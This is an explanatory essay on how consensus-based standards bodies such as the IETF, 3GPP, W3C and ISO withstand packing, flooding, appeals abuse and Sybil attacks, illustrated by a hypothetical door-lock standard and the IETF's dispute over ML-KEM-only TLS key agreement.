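# How consensus-based standards bodies withstand coordinated volume, and what it means for AI agent safety standards

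## What are consensus-based standards bodies, and what is coordinated volume?

A technical standard is a document that specifies how a product, service or process should work, in enough detail that people who have never met can build things that fit together. For example, standards define the messages a browser exchanges with a website and the radio signals between a phone and a mast. Standards bodies are the organisations in which companies, states or individuals agree on these documents. Most admit anyone who wants to take part, or any organisation that pays. Most also decide by consensus, which means that participants argue until no serious objection remains unanswered, and vote late or not at all. Some of these bodies, along with newer groups that borrow their methods, now write standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as calling tools or sending messages on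 someone's behalf.

A group that promises to hear everybody can receive more people, documents, messages or objections than it can weigh. This sometimes happens because a subject is popular and sometimes because somebody arranges it.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standards body cannot order anyone to follow its documents. Manufacturers adopt them because a phone that cannot connect to the network does not sell. Purchase contracts often make compliance mandatory, though. A network operator that buys base stations will write the relevant specifications into the contract, and a supplier that departs from them is in breach. Governments do the same when they buy. *Consensus in Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2024) cites a US government circular, OMB A-119, under which federal agencies should prefer consensus standards for the products they buy, and similar guidelines in EU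 Regulation 1025/2012.

Law can give a standard more force. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, products that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the legislation it supports. Such a standard is usually called a harmonised standard. Manufacturers can still prove compliance in other ways.

These legal uses also help explain why the bodies keep consensus. Nottingham, an engineer who worked on the web protocols HTTP/2 and QUIC, gives the familiar reason that consensus avoids the gaming and politics of voting. He adds that procurement rules and trade agreements favour standards developed by consensus, so a body that dropped it would risk the official standing of its work.

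### Who takes part and who decides

Most of the evidence on how consensus holds up under pressure comes from four bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that carry internet traffic. It has no members and expects everyone to take part as an individual, including people whose employers pay them to participate. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) specifies mobile networks. Under 3GPP's *Working Procedures* (2025), a company that wants to join must first join one of seven regional standards organisations in Europe, North America and Asia. These organisations commit to turning 3GPP's specifications into national or regional standards.

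The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardises web technology, and its members are organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers a wide range of other subjects. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and individuals and companies cannot be members. ISO shares a rulebook with its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. This year's edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first common set of procedures for both, and it took effect on 5 October (ISO, 2026).

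In all four, working groups, the committees that write a specification, do most of the drafting. A chair, called a "convenor" at ISO, runs each group.

| Body | Who may take part | Who judges consensus | What voting is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Any individual. Mailing lists are open to all; meetings carry a fee | The working group's chair, subject to appeal | Nothing. The chair looks for rough consensus, which means that the group has considered and answered every objection, though not everyone agrees |
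| 3GPP | Companies and other organisations that belong to a regional partner organisation | The technical group, under its chair | A fallback. A proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast |
| W3C | Paying member organisations, plus outside experts whom the chair and W3C staff approve | The working group's chair. A council rules on Formal Objections that staff cannot settle | A last resort to break a deadlock, with one vote per organisation |
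| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, which nominate experts to working groups | The committee's chair, while the text is still a committee draft | Approval of the later drafts. Two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |

The W3C row follows W3C's *Process Document* (2023), which a revised edition replaced in August 2025.

Each body counts something different: arguments at the IETF, companies at 3GPP, organisations at the W3C, countries at ISO. Anyone who wants to win by numbers has to add more of whatever the body counts, and the difficulty varies a great deal. Adding a voice to an IETF mailing list takes only an email address, while adding a vote at ISO means winning over a national body. The best-known attempt to do that in many countries at once is the contest over Microsoft's OOXML document format.

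### The four forms of coordinated volume

Coordinated volume is an organised effort to sway a decision through the number of people, documents, messages or objections rather than the content of the arguments. In a hypothetical example, a working group of thirty engineers is writing a standard for electronic door locks, and most of them favour one method of pairing a lock with a phone. A manufacturer called Latchwell has already built a rival method into its products and wants it in the standard.

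Latchwell could sign up forty of its sales staff a week before the meeting at which the chair hopes to settle the matter, and fill the room with them. This is packing, the use of new members or attendees to swing a decision, and it works best where decisions depend on a head count. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, calls it "vote stuffing" and argues that it should fail wherever the chair looks for unanswered technical objections and ignores the tally. 3GPP, which does sometimes vote, relies on a waiting period, under which a new member usually can't vote until the second face-to-face meeting it attends.

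It could send documents. Suppose four hundred proposed changes to the draft arrive shortly before a five-day meeting. At ten minutes each, they would take almost 67 hours, and the meeting has perhaps forty. Some of the proposals may be good, so the chair cannot discard them all. Each is a contribution, meaning a document or message submitted to a standards body for consideration, and the body's rules may require it to deal with every one. ISO/IEC require committees to respond to all comments they receive on a draft, and the committee's secretariat has twelve weeks after the main ballot to produce a report with an observation on each comment.

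Messages are even easier to produce. Over one weekend, two hundred people write to the group's mailing list that Latchwell's method is "more secure", many in identical words and none with a reason. The engineers spend Monday reading these emails, when they might have worked on a real flaw in the design. Flooding is when a body receives more documents or messages than it can review.

Or Latchwell could turn to procedure, filing separate appeals against the agenda, the minutes, the chair's finding of consensus and then the rejection of its earlier appeals. At the W3C, for example, the 2023 rules let any individual register a Formal Objection, whether or not a member employs them. Staff then have up to 90 days to look for a settlement before they must start forming a council. The council should convene within 45 days, and it has another 45 before its chair must report a delay. So a single objection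 can stay open for half a year without anybody missing a deadline. Trivial or duplicate objections can take a shorter route, but only if the potential council members agree unanimously. W3C (2025) announced a new stage for refining working groups' charters, partly to prevent avoidable Formal Objections.

### Mobilisation, Sybil attacks and capture

A large turnout is not suspect in itself. Suppose an association of blind people asks its members to write to the lock group about touchscreens they cannot use. This would be legitimate mobilisation even if it also brought two hundred messages in a weekend, because the senders care about the outcome and have something to report. Recruitment alone does not distinguish coordinated volume from legitimate mobilisation, because, as Resnick notes, IETF participants often recruit extra implementers and experts to broaden a discussion.

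They differ in whether the newcomers bring reasons that the group can examine, and a chair can find out by asking. For Resnick, only informed responses that justify a position can really "count". The IETF AIPREF Working Group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF* gives newcomers the same advice, using "I don't want to" as an example of an objection that carries no useful information.

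This line is harder to draw in practice. Advocacy groups hand out templates, and some of the people who paste one in could explain their position if anyone asked. A chair can't see their intent, which is a reason to give more weight to what people reply than to who organised the mailing. This kind of test also favours people who argue like engineers. A blind user who writes only that the lock is useless to her has reported a fact about the design, but a tired chair could easily dismiss her comment as irrelevant.

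In a Sybil attack, by contrast, one actor poses as many participants. One Latchwell employee with forty email accounts would be a Sybil attack, but Latchwell's forty salespeople are not, because they use their own names and disclose their employer. The distinction matters particularly for 3GPP, where large companies hold several memberships. Qualcomm staff, writing for PYMNTS (2024), put the total at 848 memberships in September 2023, held by about 550 companies. Companies could use multiple memberships to create volume, but they would have to do so openly. Members that belong to a larger corporate group must declare it, the other members can see the declaration, and once sixteen members of one group have voted in a ballot, the rest of that group may not vote. The W3C is stricter and treats a parent company and its subsidiaries as a single organisation with one vote. It also expects chairs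 to notice which participants share an employer and to weigh their input accordingly.

Capture is lasting control of a body's agenda or results by one interest, and it doesn't require many people. Nottingham describes a failure that people in the field call "consensus by exhaustion", in which the most persistent participants decide by default because everyone else has tired of waiting. Three patient engineers with a supportive employer could do this over several years without a visible surge in the mailing list archive. Packing may lead to capture if the newcomers stay, but they often have no reason to stay after the vote they came for.

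### Why openness exposes these bodies

The public does not elect standards bodies, so their legitimacy rests largely on the fact that the people affected by a standard could have taken part in developing it and would have been owed an answer if they objected. Openness is accordingly one of the six principles that the World Trade Organization's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade uses to identify international standards. The others are transparency, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. ISO and IEC present their procedures as a way to safeguard all six.

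Coordinated volume exploits these commitments. Open participation lets in the forty salespeople, and the duty to consider each objection means that every message they send creates work for somebody else. A comment takes a minute to write, but it takes longer to read it, check whether it contains anything new and record an answer, and volunteers do much of that work. The process also depends on good faith, and Nottingham warns that a participant who lacks it can be "catastrophically disruptive". He adds that experienced participants tend to disregard or even shun people who seem to argue in bad faith. That is understandable, but they must sometimes misjudge a newcomer who is merely clumsy.

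A standards body can restrict who takes part, but most barriers fall hardest on people who were not trying to abuse the process. ECNL (2025), a guide for civil society organisations, notes that anyone can sign up to an IETF mailing list, while meetings carry a fee. The W3C charges for membership itself. Its *Membership Fees* gives examples for 2026: 7,900 dollars a year for a non-profit in the United States, 1,905 dollars for a small company in India and 59,500 euros for a large company in France. These fees might well keep a small charity away, but they would hardly deter a determined multinational, which could cover the fees of ten small Indian companies for less than a third of what a large French one pays. A different W3C rule limits this tactic by treating two members as related, with one vote between them, if a consulting or employment contract between them affects their part in W3C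 work. The rule places almost no burden on honest members, but it relies on members to disclose these contracts, which a company that means to cheat will not do.

### How to tell whether a body held

Coordinated volume can change the result of a standards process, delay it, or discredit that process, so that the losing side, the companies that would implement the standard, or the governments that would cite it no longer accept the outcome as fair. A body may withstand one of these effects but not another, so each needs to be assessed separately.

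Latchwell might lose the argument over pairing and still gain eighteen months in which its locks face no standardised competition. Or it might win the vote, but every other manufacturer might ignore the standard because it is voluntary.

The evidence for the three effects is not equally good. Showing that volume changed a result requires knowing how the decision would have gone without it, which nobody can observe. The best guide is usually the state of the discussion before the surge or, where there was a vote, a recount that leaves out the late arrivals. Delay is easier to establish because standards bodies publish dates, although a slow committee may have been slow before the surge. Discredit shows up in appeals, resignations and refusals to implement, but these also follow fair decisions that somebody disliked.

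The last question is how much the defence burdened the body. It takes time, mainly from chairs and the few experts whose judgement the others rely on, and some of those experts may leave. Any fee, waiting period or moderation rule that the body adopts in response also counts as a burden, since it will apply to everyone who participates later.

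## How does the IETF decide without counting votes?

The IETF has no members, and so no list of people who could vote. Instead, the chair of each working group judges whether the group has reached rough consensus.

Two IETF documents describe how chairs should judge consensus without counting votes. *Working Group Guidelines* (RFC 2418; Bradner, 1998) sets the binding rules. RFC 7282, a 2014 essay by Resnick, explains the reasoning in much more detail, but it is informational and changes no rules. Resnick wrote it because he thought working groups were drifting towards majority rule.

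### Why an unanswered objection matters more than a majority

Resnick starts with the example of a chair whose group must choose between two data formats, A and B. When the chair asks whether everyone is happy with A, several people object, and even more object to B. The group looks deadlocked only because the chair asked for agreement, and engineers can nearly always name something they dislike about a design. Resnick would have the chair ask instead who cannot live with A, and why. Fewer people will answer, and the group can then examine which objections are matters of taste and which identify real faults.

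A lack of objections is not enough to establish consensus, because people may not care. Resnick thinks it absurd to declare consensus on a design that nobody actively supports. The number of supporters therefore still matters a little, because a proposal needs some support before objections to it are worth discussing.

The group must address every objection, but it need not change the design to accommodate it. People have not addressed an objection if they merely reply that it is invalid, however many of them do so. For example, an engineer might complain that protocol X is clumsy and that protocol Y is more elegant. The others might agree, but reply that they already have a lot of working code similar to X and that an untested design is riskier. The chair can then declare rough consensus even though the engineer still disagrees.

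An objection also remains open when its author stops talking. Someone who gives up from fatigue has not agreed, and two people who drop their objections to each other's proposals leave two problems unsolved. In principle, this protects a group from what Nottingham calls "consensus by exhaustion". *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a proposal the IETF has not adopted, would loosen the protection slightly by treating an objection as addressed once its author declines to press it, even if the design stays the same. The chair would still have to ask, since silence would not count as withdrawal in a dispute. But a tired objector who answered "do what you want" would probably have withdrawn under the proposal, though not under the 2014 essay.

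At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option. The hum gives the chair a rough sense of the group's opinion and of which objections to discuss first. Resnick prefers it to a show of hands, which makes the exact number seem important, and he notes that some groups have tossed a coin to decide what to discuss first. The group still has to deal with the objections to whichever option comes out ahead. The wording and order of the questions can change the result of a hum, and somebody with a serious concern may keep quiet when the room sounds unanimous. Latchwell's forty salespeople could hum too, and might get their pairing method discussed first. In a tired group that is a real advantage, though a much smaller one than winning a vote.

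### One hundred people against five

Many IETF participants find it hard to accept Resnick's conclusion that a group can lack rough consensus even when a large majority agrees. In one hypothetical case, a hundred people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down when traffic builds up. Nobody answers the warning. During last call, the fixed period for final comments, all hundred supporters write that the document is ready. About 95% of the participants are in favour, but there is no rough consensus because the group has ignored a technical fault.

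In the opposite case, six experts have designed a protocol around a well-known algorithm. One of them prefers his own, which runs especially well on his hardware. The other five reply that the existing algorithm is widely used, carries less risk and works acceptably on his hardware too. The chair finds rough consensus and issues a last call. The objector then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, and they all write to the list in support of his algorithm. The chair replies to each of them with the group's earlier answer and asks whether they have anything to add. Nobody does, so the chair may declare rough consensus even though five people support the design and a hundred oppose it.

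Resnick holds that recruits who are experienced engineers must in principle, like any other recruits, respond to the answer the group has already given. He concedes that in practice their experience would make the chair's decision harder, and that it is probably the hardest one a chair can face. He also thinks that a group in this situation could put the whole idea of consensus at risk. The chair's test relies on recruits having nothing to say when asked, which is less safe to assume now that AI can write a plausible reason for each of them.

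### What the binding rules say

Bradner's rules are less clear. The group's "dominant view" should prevail, but volume and persistence do not make a view dominant. A chair may determine consensus by a show of hands, a hum or any other method the group accepts. Bradner adds that 51% of a group is too little for rough consensus and that 99% is "better than rough", and leaves anything in between to the chair. Under these rules, a chair could reasonably approve the congested protocol with 95% support.

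Resnick acknowledges that his account departs from how some people had described rough consensus. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), which responded to an earlier version, argued that the weight given to minority views significantly extended the IETF's model and did not merely clarify it. Resnick promised in reply to make that clearer. A chair can therefore cite a binding rule for counting heads, but has to rely partly on Resnick's essay to ignore the count.

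The IETF is now rewriting RFC 2418. In March, *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures*, edited by Salz, Schinazi and Bradner (2026), called the percentages confusing and proposed referring readers to RFC 7282 instead. The responsible working group agreed in July to leave the percentages out. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), one participant's reason was that even 99% cannot override a valid, unresolved technical objection. Others complained that "rules lawyers" kept quoting the numbers. But the July draft by Salz and colleagues still refers to the dominant view and the show of hands. Nottingham and Resnick would remove these too.

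### A last call with 120 messages

Suppose the group working on door locks issues a last call on its draft, and 120 messages arrive in two weeks. Thirty support the draft and ninety oppose it. Latchwell had requested most of the opposing messages.

| What the messages contain | Messages | What the group replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the draft | 30 | Nothing | Evidence of support |
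| A request to use Latchwell's method, without a reason | 46 | The chair asks for reasons and gets none | Nothing to weigh |
| Latchwell's method pairs faster | 24 | True, but it fails without an internet connection | Answered, no change |
| The draft's method drains the battery | 12 | Tests on two working locks show no difference | Answered, no change |
| One paragraph has two possible meanings | 7 | The editor rewrites it | Answered, text changed |
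| A thief could record the pairing signal and replay it to open the door | 1 | Nothing | Open |

If the group counted votes, the draft would lose by three to one. It also cannot go forward yet under Resnick's rule, but only because the objection in the last message is still unanswered. The other three objections have answers, and the 46 requests contain nothing the group could answer.

The group now changes the design so that each pairing uses a fresh random number, which makes a recorded signal useless. The person who raised the problem is satisfied. The draft still loses a new count, 31 to 89, but the rule allows the chair to declare rough consensus because all four objections have answers.

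Counting could also have led to the opposite error. If the other 119 messages had all supported the original draft, support would have been 99.2%. That is better than rough by the standard in Bradner's text, but the thief could still have opened the door.

This depends on the chair reading the messages. At three minutes each, 120 messages take six hours, not including the time needed to write to the 46 people who gave no reason. A chair who skims could easily mistake the message about the replay attack for another vague complaint about security. Coordinated volume can therefore do damage even when votes aren't counted, because it can hide the one objection that matters.

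### What supports the chair

Bradner allows chairs to reduce the load by rejecting or deferring input that repeats a settled point, would change a settled decision only slightly, concerns a topic the group has not yet opened, or falls outside the group's charter.

The mailing list protects against a packed meeting. If people in the room decide something that the list has not discussed, or that differs significantly from an earlier consensus there, the group must review the decision on the list. Absent engineers normally get two weeks to object. But Bradner also writes that if a hundred people attended the meeting and only a few on the list disagree, the chair should treat the consensus as confirmed, so a packed room could still succeed if the chair looked only at the numbers. The same passage calls for enough time to consider any objections, so a careful chair would still read what the few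 dissenters wrote. After a document leaves the working group, it goes through another two-week last call, open to the whole IETF, and a review by the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee that approves standards.

Running code, meaning working implementations of a specification, is much harder to produce in bulk than messages. Nottingham and Resnick would let chairs count implementers' interest as evidence that people will use a design, and give more weight to working software and successful tests than to a promise to build it. Forty salespeople cannot write a lock's firmware over a weekend, but Latchwell already sells locks that use its method, so it has running code while its opponents may have only a draft. Such evidence tends to favour whoever built something first, as it did protocol X in Resnick's example. The IETF does not require running code. The reader in the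 2013 review pointed out that working groups prefer practical experience but have always made some decisions without it.

Moderation deals with people who disrupt discussion. *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026) describes the older procedures as slow, inconsistent and poorly suited to someone who disrupts several lists at once. The new policy creates a team of at least five moderators to work with chairs. Measures include rate limits, approval of messages before they are posted, and temporary or indefinite suspension. Dissent from the rough consensus is not disruptive in itself, and anyone may appeal a moderation decision other than a refusal to readmit a suspended person. The older rules apply until the IESG approves the team's procedures and the policy takes effect.

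These measures are much better suited to one person who posts fifty times than to fifty people who each post once, since none of the fifty has done anything unusual. Eggert and Lear classify unsolicited bulk messages as disruptive and let chairs treat them as spam, but they do not say whether this covers fifty employees who each send their own copy of a template. A chair who applied the policy to those employees might also silence the blind users who wrote in about touchscreens.

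### What if the chair is wrong?

The IETF avoids crowd rule by giving more power to one or two chairs. Chairs need the technical competence to judge whether an objection is sound and whether the reply is adequate, and Resnick admits that many have little experience leading large volunteer groups. Their power is also unusually broad. Nottingham and Resnick compare the IETF with ISO, which defines consensus as requiring that no important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition on substantial issues. An IETF chair can proceed despite a well-founded objection that its author still maintains, if the alternatives are worse.

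Chairs may also not be neutral. Salz and colleagues note that chairs are not paid for the role, so many presumably rely on an employer's support. A friendly chair would help Latchwell more than forty salespeople would. Nottingham and Resnick would advise chairs not to judge consensus on their own documents or proposals, and to leave those decisions to another chair or to the area director, who supervises several working groups. They do not restrict chairs whose employers have a stake in the result.

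A chair's mistakes are easier to catch when the chair gives reasons. Resnick expects the chair to explain to objectors why the group will not accommodate them. Nottingham and Resnick would require a written explanation when a chair dismisses an objection after full discussion, but not when the chair sets it aside early as trivial, off-topic or already answered. A chair who wrongly dismissed the replay attack as already answered would therefore have no firm duty to explain why.

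The appeals process is the main answer to this worry. A participant who disputes a decision appeals first to the chair and then to the area director. The next levels are the IESG, which consists mainly of the area directors, and then the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate oversight committee. Participants must start each appeal within two months of the decision becoming public. They can appeal further to the board of the Internet Society, but *This Review is for Everyone* (2026), a message on an internet history mailing list, describes this step as very narrow. The board can rule only on whether the procedures themselves were inadequate.

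A recent case shows how the steps work. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, a leading objector in the IETF's dispute over the ML-KEM encryption method, raised criminal antitrust law on the mailing list of the group writing the new moderation policy. The chair asked participants to stop discussing it, and the area director upheld that request. Bernstein appealed to the IESG on 27 August 2025. The IESG denied the appeal 51 days later, in its response to *Complaint regarding censorship of MODPOD list* (2025), because the topic was outside the group's charter. The area director took no part in that decision. Two of Bernstein's complaints to the IAB on other matters took 67 and 76 days.

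Appeals can become a form of coordinated volume, and both committees have recently tightened their requirements. The IESG (2025) statement of October requires an appeal to identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought. A submission that contains any legal claims is entirely out of scope, and the appellant must take those claims to the IETF's administrative company. The IAB (2026) adopted similar requirements in February. It also refuses "egregiously verbose" appeals and no longer lets appellants revise an appeal once it has accepted it. The ban on revisions may well be a response to Bernstein, who had supplemented one of his complaints three times. Both committees publish their reasons for refusing an appeal and allow at least fourteen days for a corrected one, which limits the harm to an honest appellant who made a mistake. The IESG also permits appeals against its refusals, so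 a persistent appellant can still create work.

Appeals sometimes succeed. *Appeal records* (Alvestrand, 2003) reported that the IESG's new appeals page listed three cases, of which one succeeded, one failed and one was withdrawn. Three cases from more than twenty years ago are weak evidence of how likely an appeal is to succeed today.

The people who hear appeals are also close to the people they judge. Area directors approve and can remove chairs, and they sit on the IESG when it reviews a fellow director's decision. The director concerned may step aside, as happened in Bernstein's case, but the others remain colleagues. The IAB is more distant, but by its own account it has the final word only on whether the IETF followed its procedures and cannot make a decision that belongs to the IESG. Procedural review offers little protection when the rules leave a decision to somebody's judgement.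 In January 2026, for example, the IAB found no violation in how the IESG had handled an appeal, because the rules let the IESG choose its own method.

Outsiders cannot always see how these committees reached their decisions. The IAB (2025) rejected Bernstein's complaint that area directors discuss appeals in private, citing long-standing practice at the IETF and elsewhere. Bernstein (2026), in *Conclusion of the last call on draft-ietf-procon-2026bis-08*, later objected to new wording under which disputes would require open discussion only "where appropriate". His objection has merit, because an appellant who sees only the verdict will struggle to show that nobody considered the argument. Private discussion makes it easier for committee members to be frank and to change their minds, but it also makes a well-reasoned written decision more important.

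Appeals can address more than procedure. Resnick considers a technical error a valid ground for appeal in every case, so the lock group's critic could argue that the chair had missed the replay attack. Whoever hears that appeal must understand the attack and the group's reasons for ignoring it, and may have to read the same 120 messages. Resnick expects an appeals body to find this "incredibly difficult" when five people oppose a hundred.

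## Did rough consensus hold in the IETF's dispute over post-quantum encryption?

From April 2025 to the autumn of 2026, the IETF working group for Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, argued over a nine-page document. The dispute included an adoption call, three working group last calls, a last call open to the whole IETF and a series of appeals. Opponents urged outsiders to write in, and the chairs eventually had to say whose opinions they had weighed. The case resembles Resnick's hundred recruits, except that some of the dissenters were well-known cryptographers who gave reasons for their objections.

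### What was at stake

A browser and a website start a connection by agreeing on a secret key. The older method relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, so an attacker can record traffic now and try to decrypt it once such a computer exists. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST standardised in 2024, should resist quantum computers, but its software is much newer. A hybrid runs both methods, so an attacker has to break both to read a session. The disputed draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), specifies ML-KEM alone.

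Dropping the elliptic curve from the hybrid shrinks the key only from 1,216 bytes to 1,184, but it leaves one method to run instead of two and suits buyers whose rules prescribe ML-KEM by itself. However, security consultant Ivezic (2026) warns in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, an account of the dispute, that if ML-KEM fails, an attack on recorded connections would expose every session captured since deployment.

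Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, recalls an experiment that protected tens of millions of TLS connections with SIKE, another method meant to resist quantum computers. Researchers later broke SIKE, and one attack takes only 11 seconds to break its larger keys. The traffic stayed protected against ordinary computers because the experiment had kept the elliptic-curve layer.

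Implementers could use ML-KEM alone in TLS with or without an RFC. TLS already had identifiers for it, and John Mattsson, an Ericsson engineer, told the group in November 2025 that the encryption library OpenSSL had shipped it. Supporters wanted a stable text for other standards and purchase contracts to cite, and opponents feared that contracts would do so.

### Four counts of one adoption call

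In April 2025 the chairs asked whether the group should adopt the draft as a working text. Deirdre Connolly, the draft's author, is one of the group's three chairs and recused herself, so Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner judged the result. Two weeks later they announced that the group seemed to have consensus, without explaining how they had reached that judgment. Participants began counting the responses themselves, and did so again in later rounds.

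| Call | Who counted | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, April 2025 | Thomas Bellebaum, a participant | 22 | 7 |
| Adoption, April 2025 | Bernstein | 20, plus 2 with conditions | 7 |
| Adoption, April 2025 | The area director, at the time | The "vast majority" of 67 responses | "A few" |
| Adoption, April 2025 | The area director, in November | 23, with 1 person ambivalent | 6 |
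| Second last call, February 2026 | An opponent | 21 | 22 |
| Third last call, June and July 2026 | The chairs, among existing participants and people with expertise | "Roughly 7/10" | No figure |

The counts of people who answered the adoption call agree closely. About three-quarters of them wanted to adopt the draft. The figure of 67 was probably a count of messages, since nobody else found more than thirty people. Bernstein complained that the figure made the opposition look tiny, and asked the chairs to explain their method on the mailing list.

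The area director, Paul Wouters, replied that the chairs did not have to explain something they considered obvious unless Bernstein appealed. He also said in advance that he would answer such an appeal by pointing to "the overwhelming majority being in favour" of adoption, provided that the method stayed optional and carried no recommendation. This was an odd answer, because the IETF does not decide by majority, and it committed him to a conclusion before he had seen the appeal.

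Bernstein made six submissions before anyone addressed his question, according to his own chronology. The area director refused one complaint in June. The IESG sent Bernstein back to the area directors in October, and Wouters then rejected a revised complaint because it did not follow a format that the IESG had published six days before. Bernstein says he could not find any announcement of the new rules that predated his filing.

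The IESG (2025) disagreed, writing that Bernstein was repeating procedural points it had already answered and had never stated his real question concisely. It still identified that question, whether the chairs had properly called rough consensus, and told Wouters to answer it. Wouters agreed with the chairs a day later, 197 days after Bernstein had first asked.

Wouters's answer was better than the wait suggests. He listed all thirty people and the side each took, then addressed the main objections. He noted, for example, that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM and that many buyers outside the US government also follow NIST's requirements. Bernstein replied that Wouters had still not defined rough consensus or answered him point by point. The larger weakness was that the IESG had asked Wouters to review a decision he had publicly defended in April.

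### Two last calls without consensus

The first working group last call ended on 26 November 2025. Writing for the chairs, Salowey reported that the largest number of participants wanted to publish the draft as it stood, a significant number wanted changes first, and a small, vocal group opposed publication. The chairs found no consensus and asked Connolly to add text on why users might prefer the hybrid.

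This decision is good evidence that the chairs were not simply following the largest group, which supported the draft. The chairs held it back because too many people wanted to know when it was safe to use ML-KEM alone.

The chairs had put Bernstein's messages under moderation for 30 days from 17 October, citing disruptive behaviour, so the restriction covered the first eleven days of the last call. They also disputed a legal notice he attached to his messages to forbid modified copies. The IESG considered the notice contrary to its rules, and the chairs cited an IESG statement on such notices when they acted against him again in November. They later apologised for blocking one of his messages by accident. Bernstein calls the moderation censorship. He could still publish elsewhere, but restricting a leading objector during a last call makes any later finding of consensus harder to trust.

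In the second last call, in February 2026, Salowey asked the people who had wanted the new text whether it satisfied them and whether they now supported publication. The two sides were now nearly even, with 22 against and 21 in favour by an opponent's count. Bernstein published the objectors' names with links to what they had written, so anyone could check that half of the count.

In the same round, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi (2026) asked the chairs to record his opposition as a "blocking objection". David Adrian, a supporter of the draft, answered that "rough consensus is not veto-based". Adrian was right that no participant can stop an IETF document by calling an objection blocking. The chairs still had to determine whether the group had answered his objection, and they did not move the draft forward.

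### Outsiders join the third last call

The chairs tried again on 24 June. Salowey (2026), in *WG Last Call*, asked only whether the group should publish a document specifying ML-KEM alone. The chairs would push to finish the draft if the answer was yes, and the group would drop it if there was no rough consensus.

Salowey gave several reasons for asking a third time. The group had agreed to mark one hybrid as recommended in the public registry of TLS methods, while ML-KEM on its own would remain without a recommendation. Some objectors had worried about keys being reused across connections, and a change to TLS itself now prohibited that. Kobeissi had updated a formal model of TLS, and the chairs thought his results supported the security of both options. Three other standards bodies, O-RAN, IEEE 802.11 and 3GPP, had also sent official statements. Salowey described all three as supporting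 publication, though by Ivezic's account 3GPP had asked only for stable references.

He asked participants to state whether they supported publication and to refrain from further discussion, because most arguments had come up many times. They continued the discussion anyway, and the thread's archive lists more than 200 replies from over 80 people, compared with the thirty who had taken a position on adoption. At three minutes a message, the replies would take ten hours to read.

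Some of the newcomers arrived because opponents had asked for help. On 2 July, Andrew Lee, who also argued repeatedly on the TLS list, posted *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* to a separate cryptography mailing list. Lee (2026) told readers that "the vote closes July 8" and that ML-KEM alone was "strictly worse by every measure". His message also contained technical arguments that a recruit could have used. Dukhovni (2026) replied on the same list that publication would only provide a stable description for people who chose to use ML-KEM alone.

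Bernstein published his objections on his blog. The index of *cr.yp.to* (2026) lists nine posts in a series called "NSA and IETF", six of which appeared while one of the working group's last calls was open. The timing could reflect a campaign or an expert's wish to have his objections read before the deadline, and the IETF's rules don't forbid either.

Peter Gutmann, another participant, wrote in the thread Lee started that both sides had tried to stack the vote in a way that made Microsoft's OOXML campaign look tame (Gutmann, 2026). The comparison exaggerates the scale, because OOXML involved national standards bodies in many countries and this dispute brought some eighty people to one mailing list. Gutmann added that the IETF votes, however hard it pretends otherwise, and that its leaders can then declare consensus whether or not any exists. His complaint about voting is more convincing.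 Salowey had asked for a yes or no and discouraged debate, so Lee reasonably called it a vote.

Public evidence of recruitment is also stronger for the opponents than for the supporters. Official statements from other bodies put pressure on a group, as do engineers whose employers want to sell a product, but neither amounts to recruiting people to sway it.

### What did "roughly 7/10" measure?

On 19 July, Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. As Ivezic reports, more people had supported publication than opposed it, but Salowey wrote that raw counts do not establish rough consensus. The chairs had looked separately at people who already took part in the group or had demonstrated expertise, and put support among these people at "roughly 7/10".

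This was a sensible defence against recruits. A hundred new email addresses would have barely changed the fraction, and the chairs did not need to work out who had organised whom. The filter also kept the best-known opponents, since Bernstein, Kobeissi and the cryptographer Tanja Lange all have obvious expertise.

However, Resnick's defence relies on filtering arguments, while the TLS chairs chose which people to count and then reported a share. That share, seven in ten, falls in the wide range that Bradner's rules leave to a chair's judgement, and the other three in ten could still have an objection that nobody has answered.

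Within hours, Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked the chairs for the numbers and the method they had used to weigh the responses. Salowey replied the next day that the messages were public and that no particular threshold defined rough consensus. He wrote that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

The refusal had some justification. A published list of who counted as an expert would have embarrassed colleagues and probably drawn appeals of its own, and any threshold would have shown the next campaign what it had to meet. But the chairs could have explained how they identified experienced participants without grading anyone by name. They could also have explained why they thought each main objection had an answer, much as Wouters did for the adoption call. Ivezic thinks the group's decision to publish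 was defensible but criticises the chairs for offering a fraction that nobody could reproduce, and both judgements seem right.

### Did the objections get answers?

Some changes to the draft clearly resolved objections. The prohibition on reusing keys dealt with one concern, and Bernstein agreed with the chairs that it had satisfied the objector who cared most about that concern. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had pressed for a formal analysis, wrote that the new draft resolved his technical objections. He gave no opinion on publication.

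The most encouraging example was a comment by Jacob Appelbaum, deep in the long June thread. He pointed out that ML-KEM shows the other party to a connection some raw output from a random number generator. If the generator is weak, that party may be able to predict its next output. The comment resembled the single message about a replay attack in the door lock example, and the chairs noticed it despite the volume of messages. The next version of the draft warned implementers about the danger.

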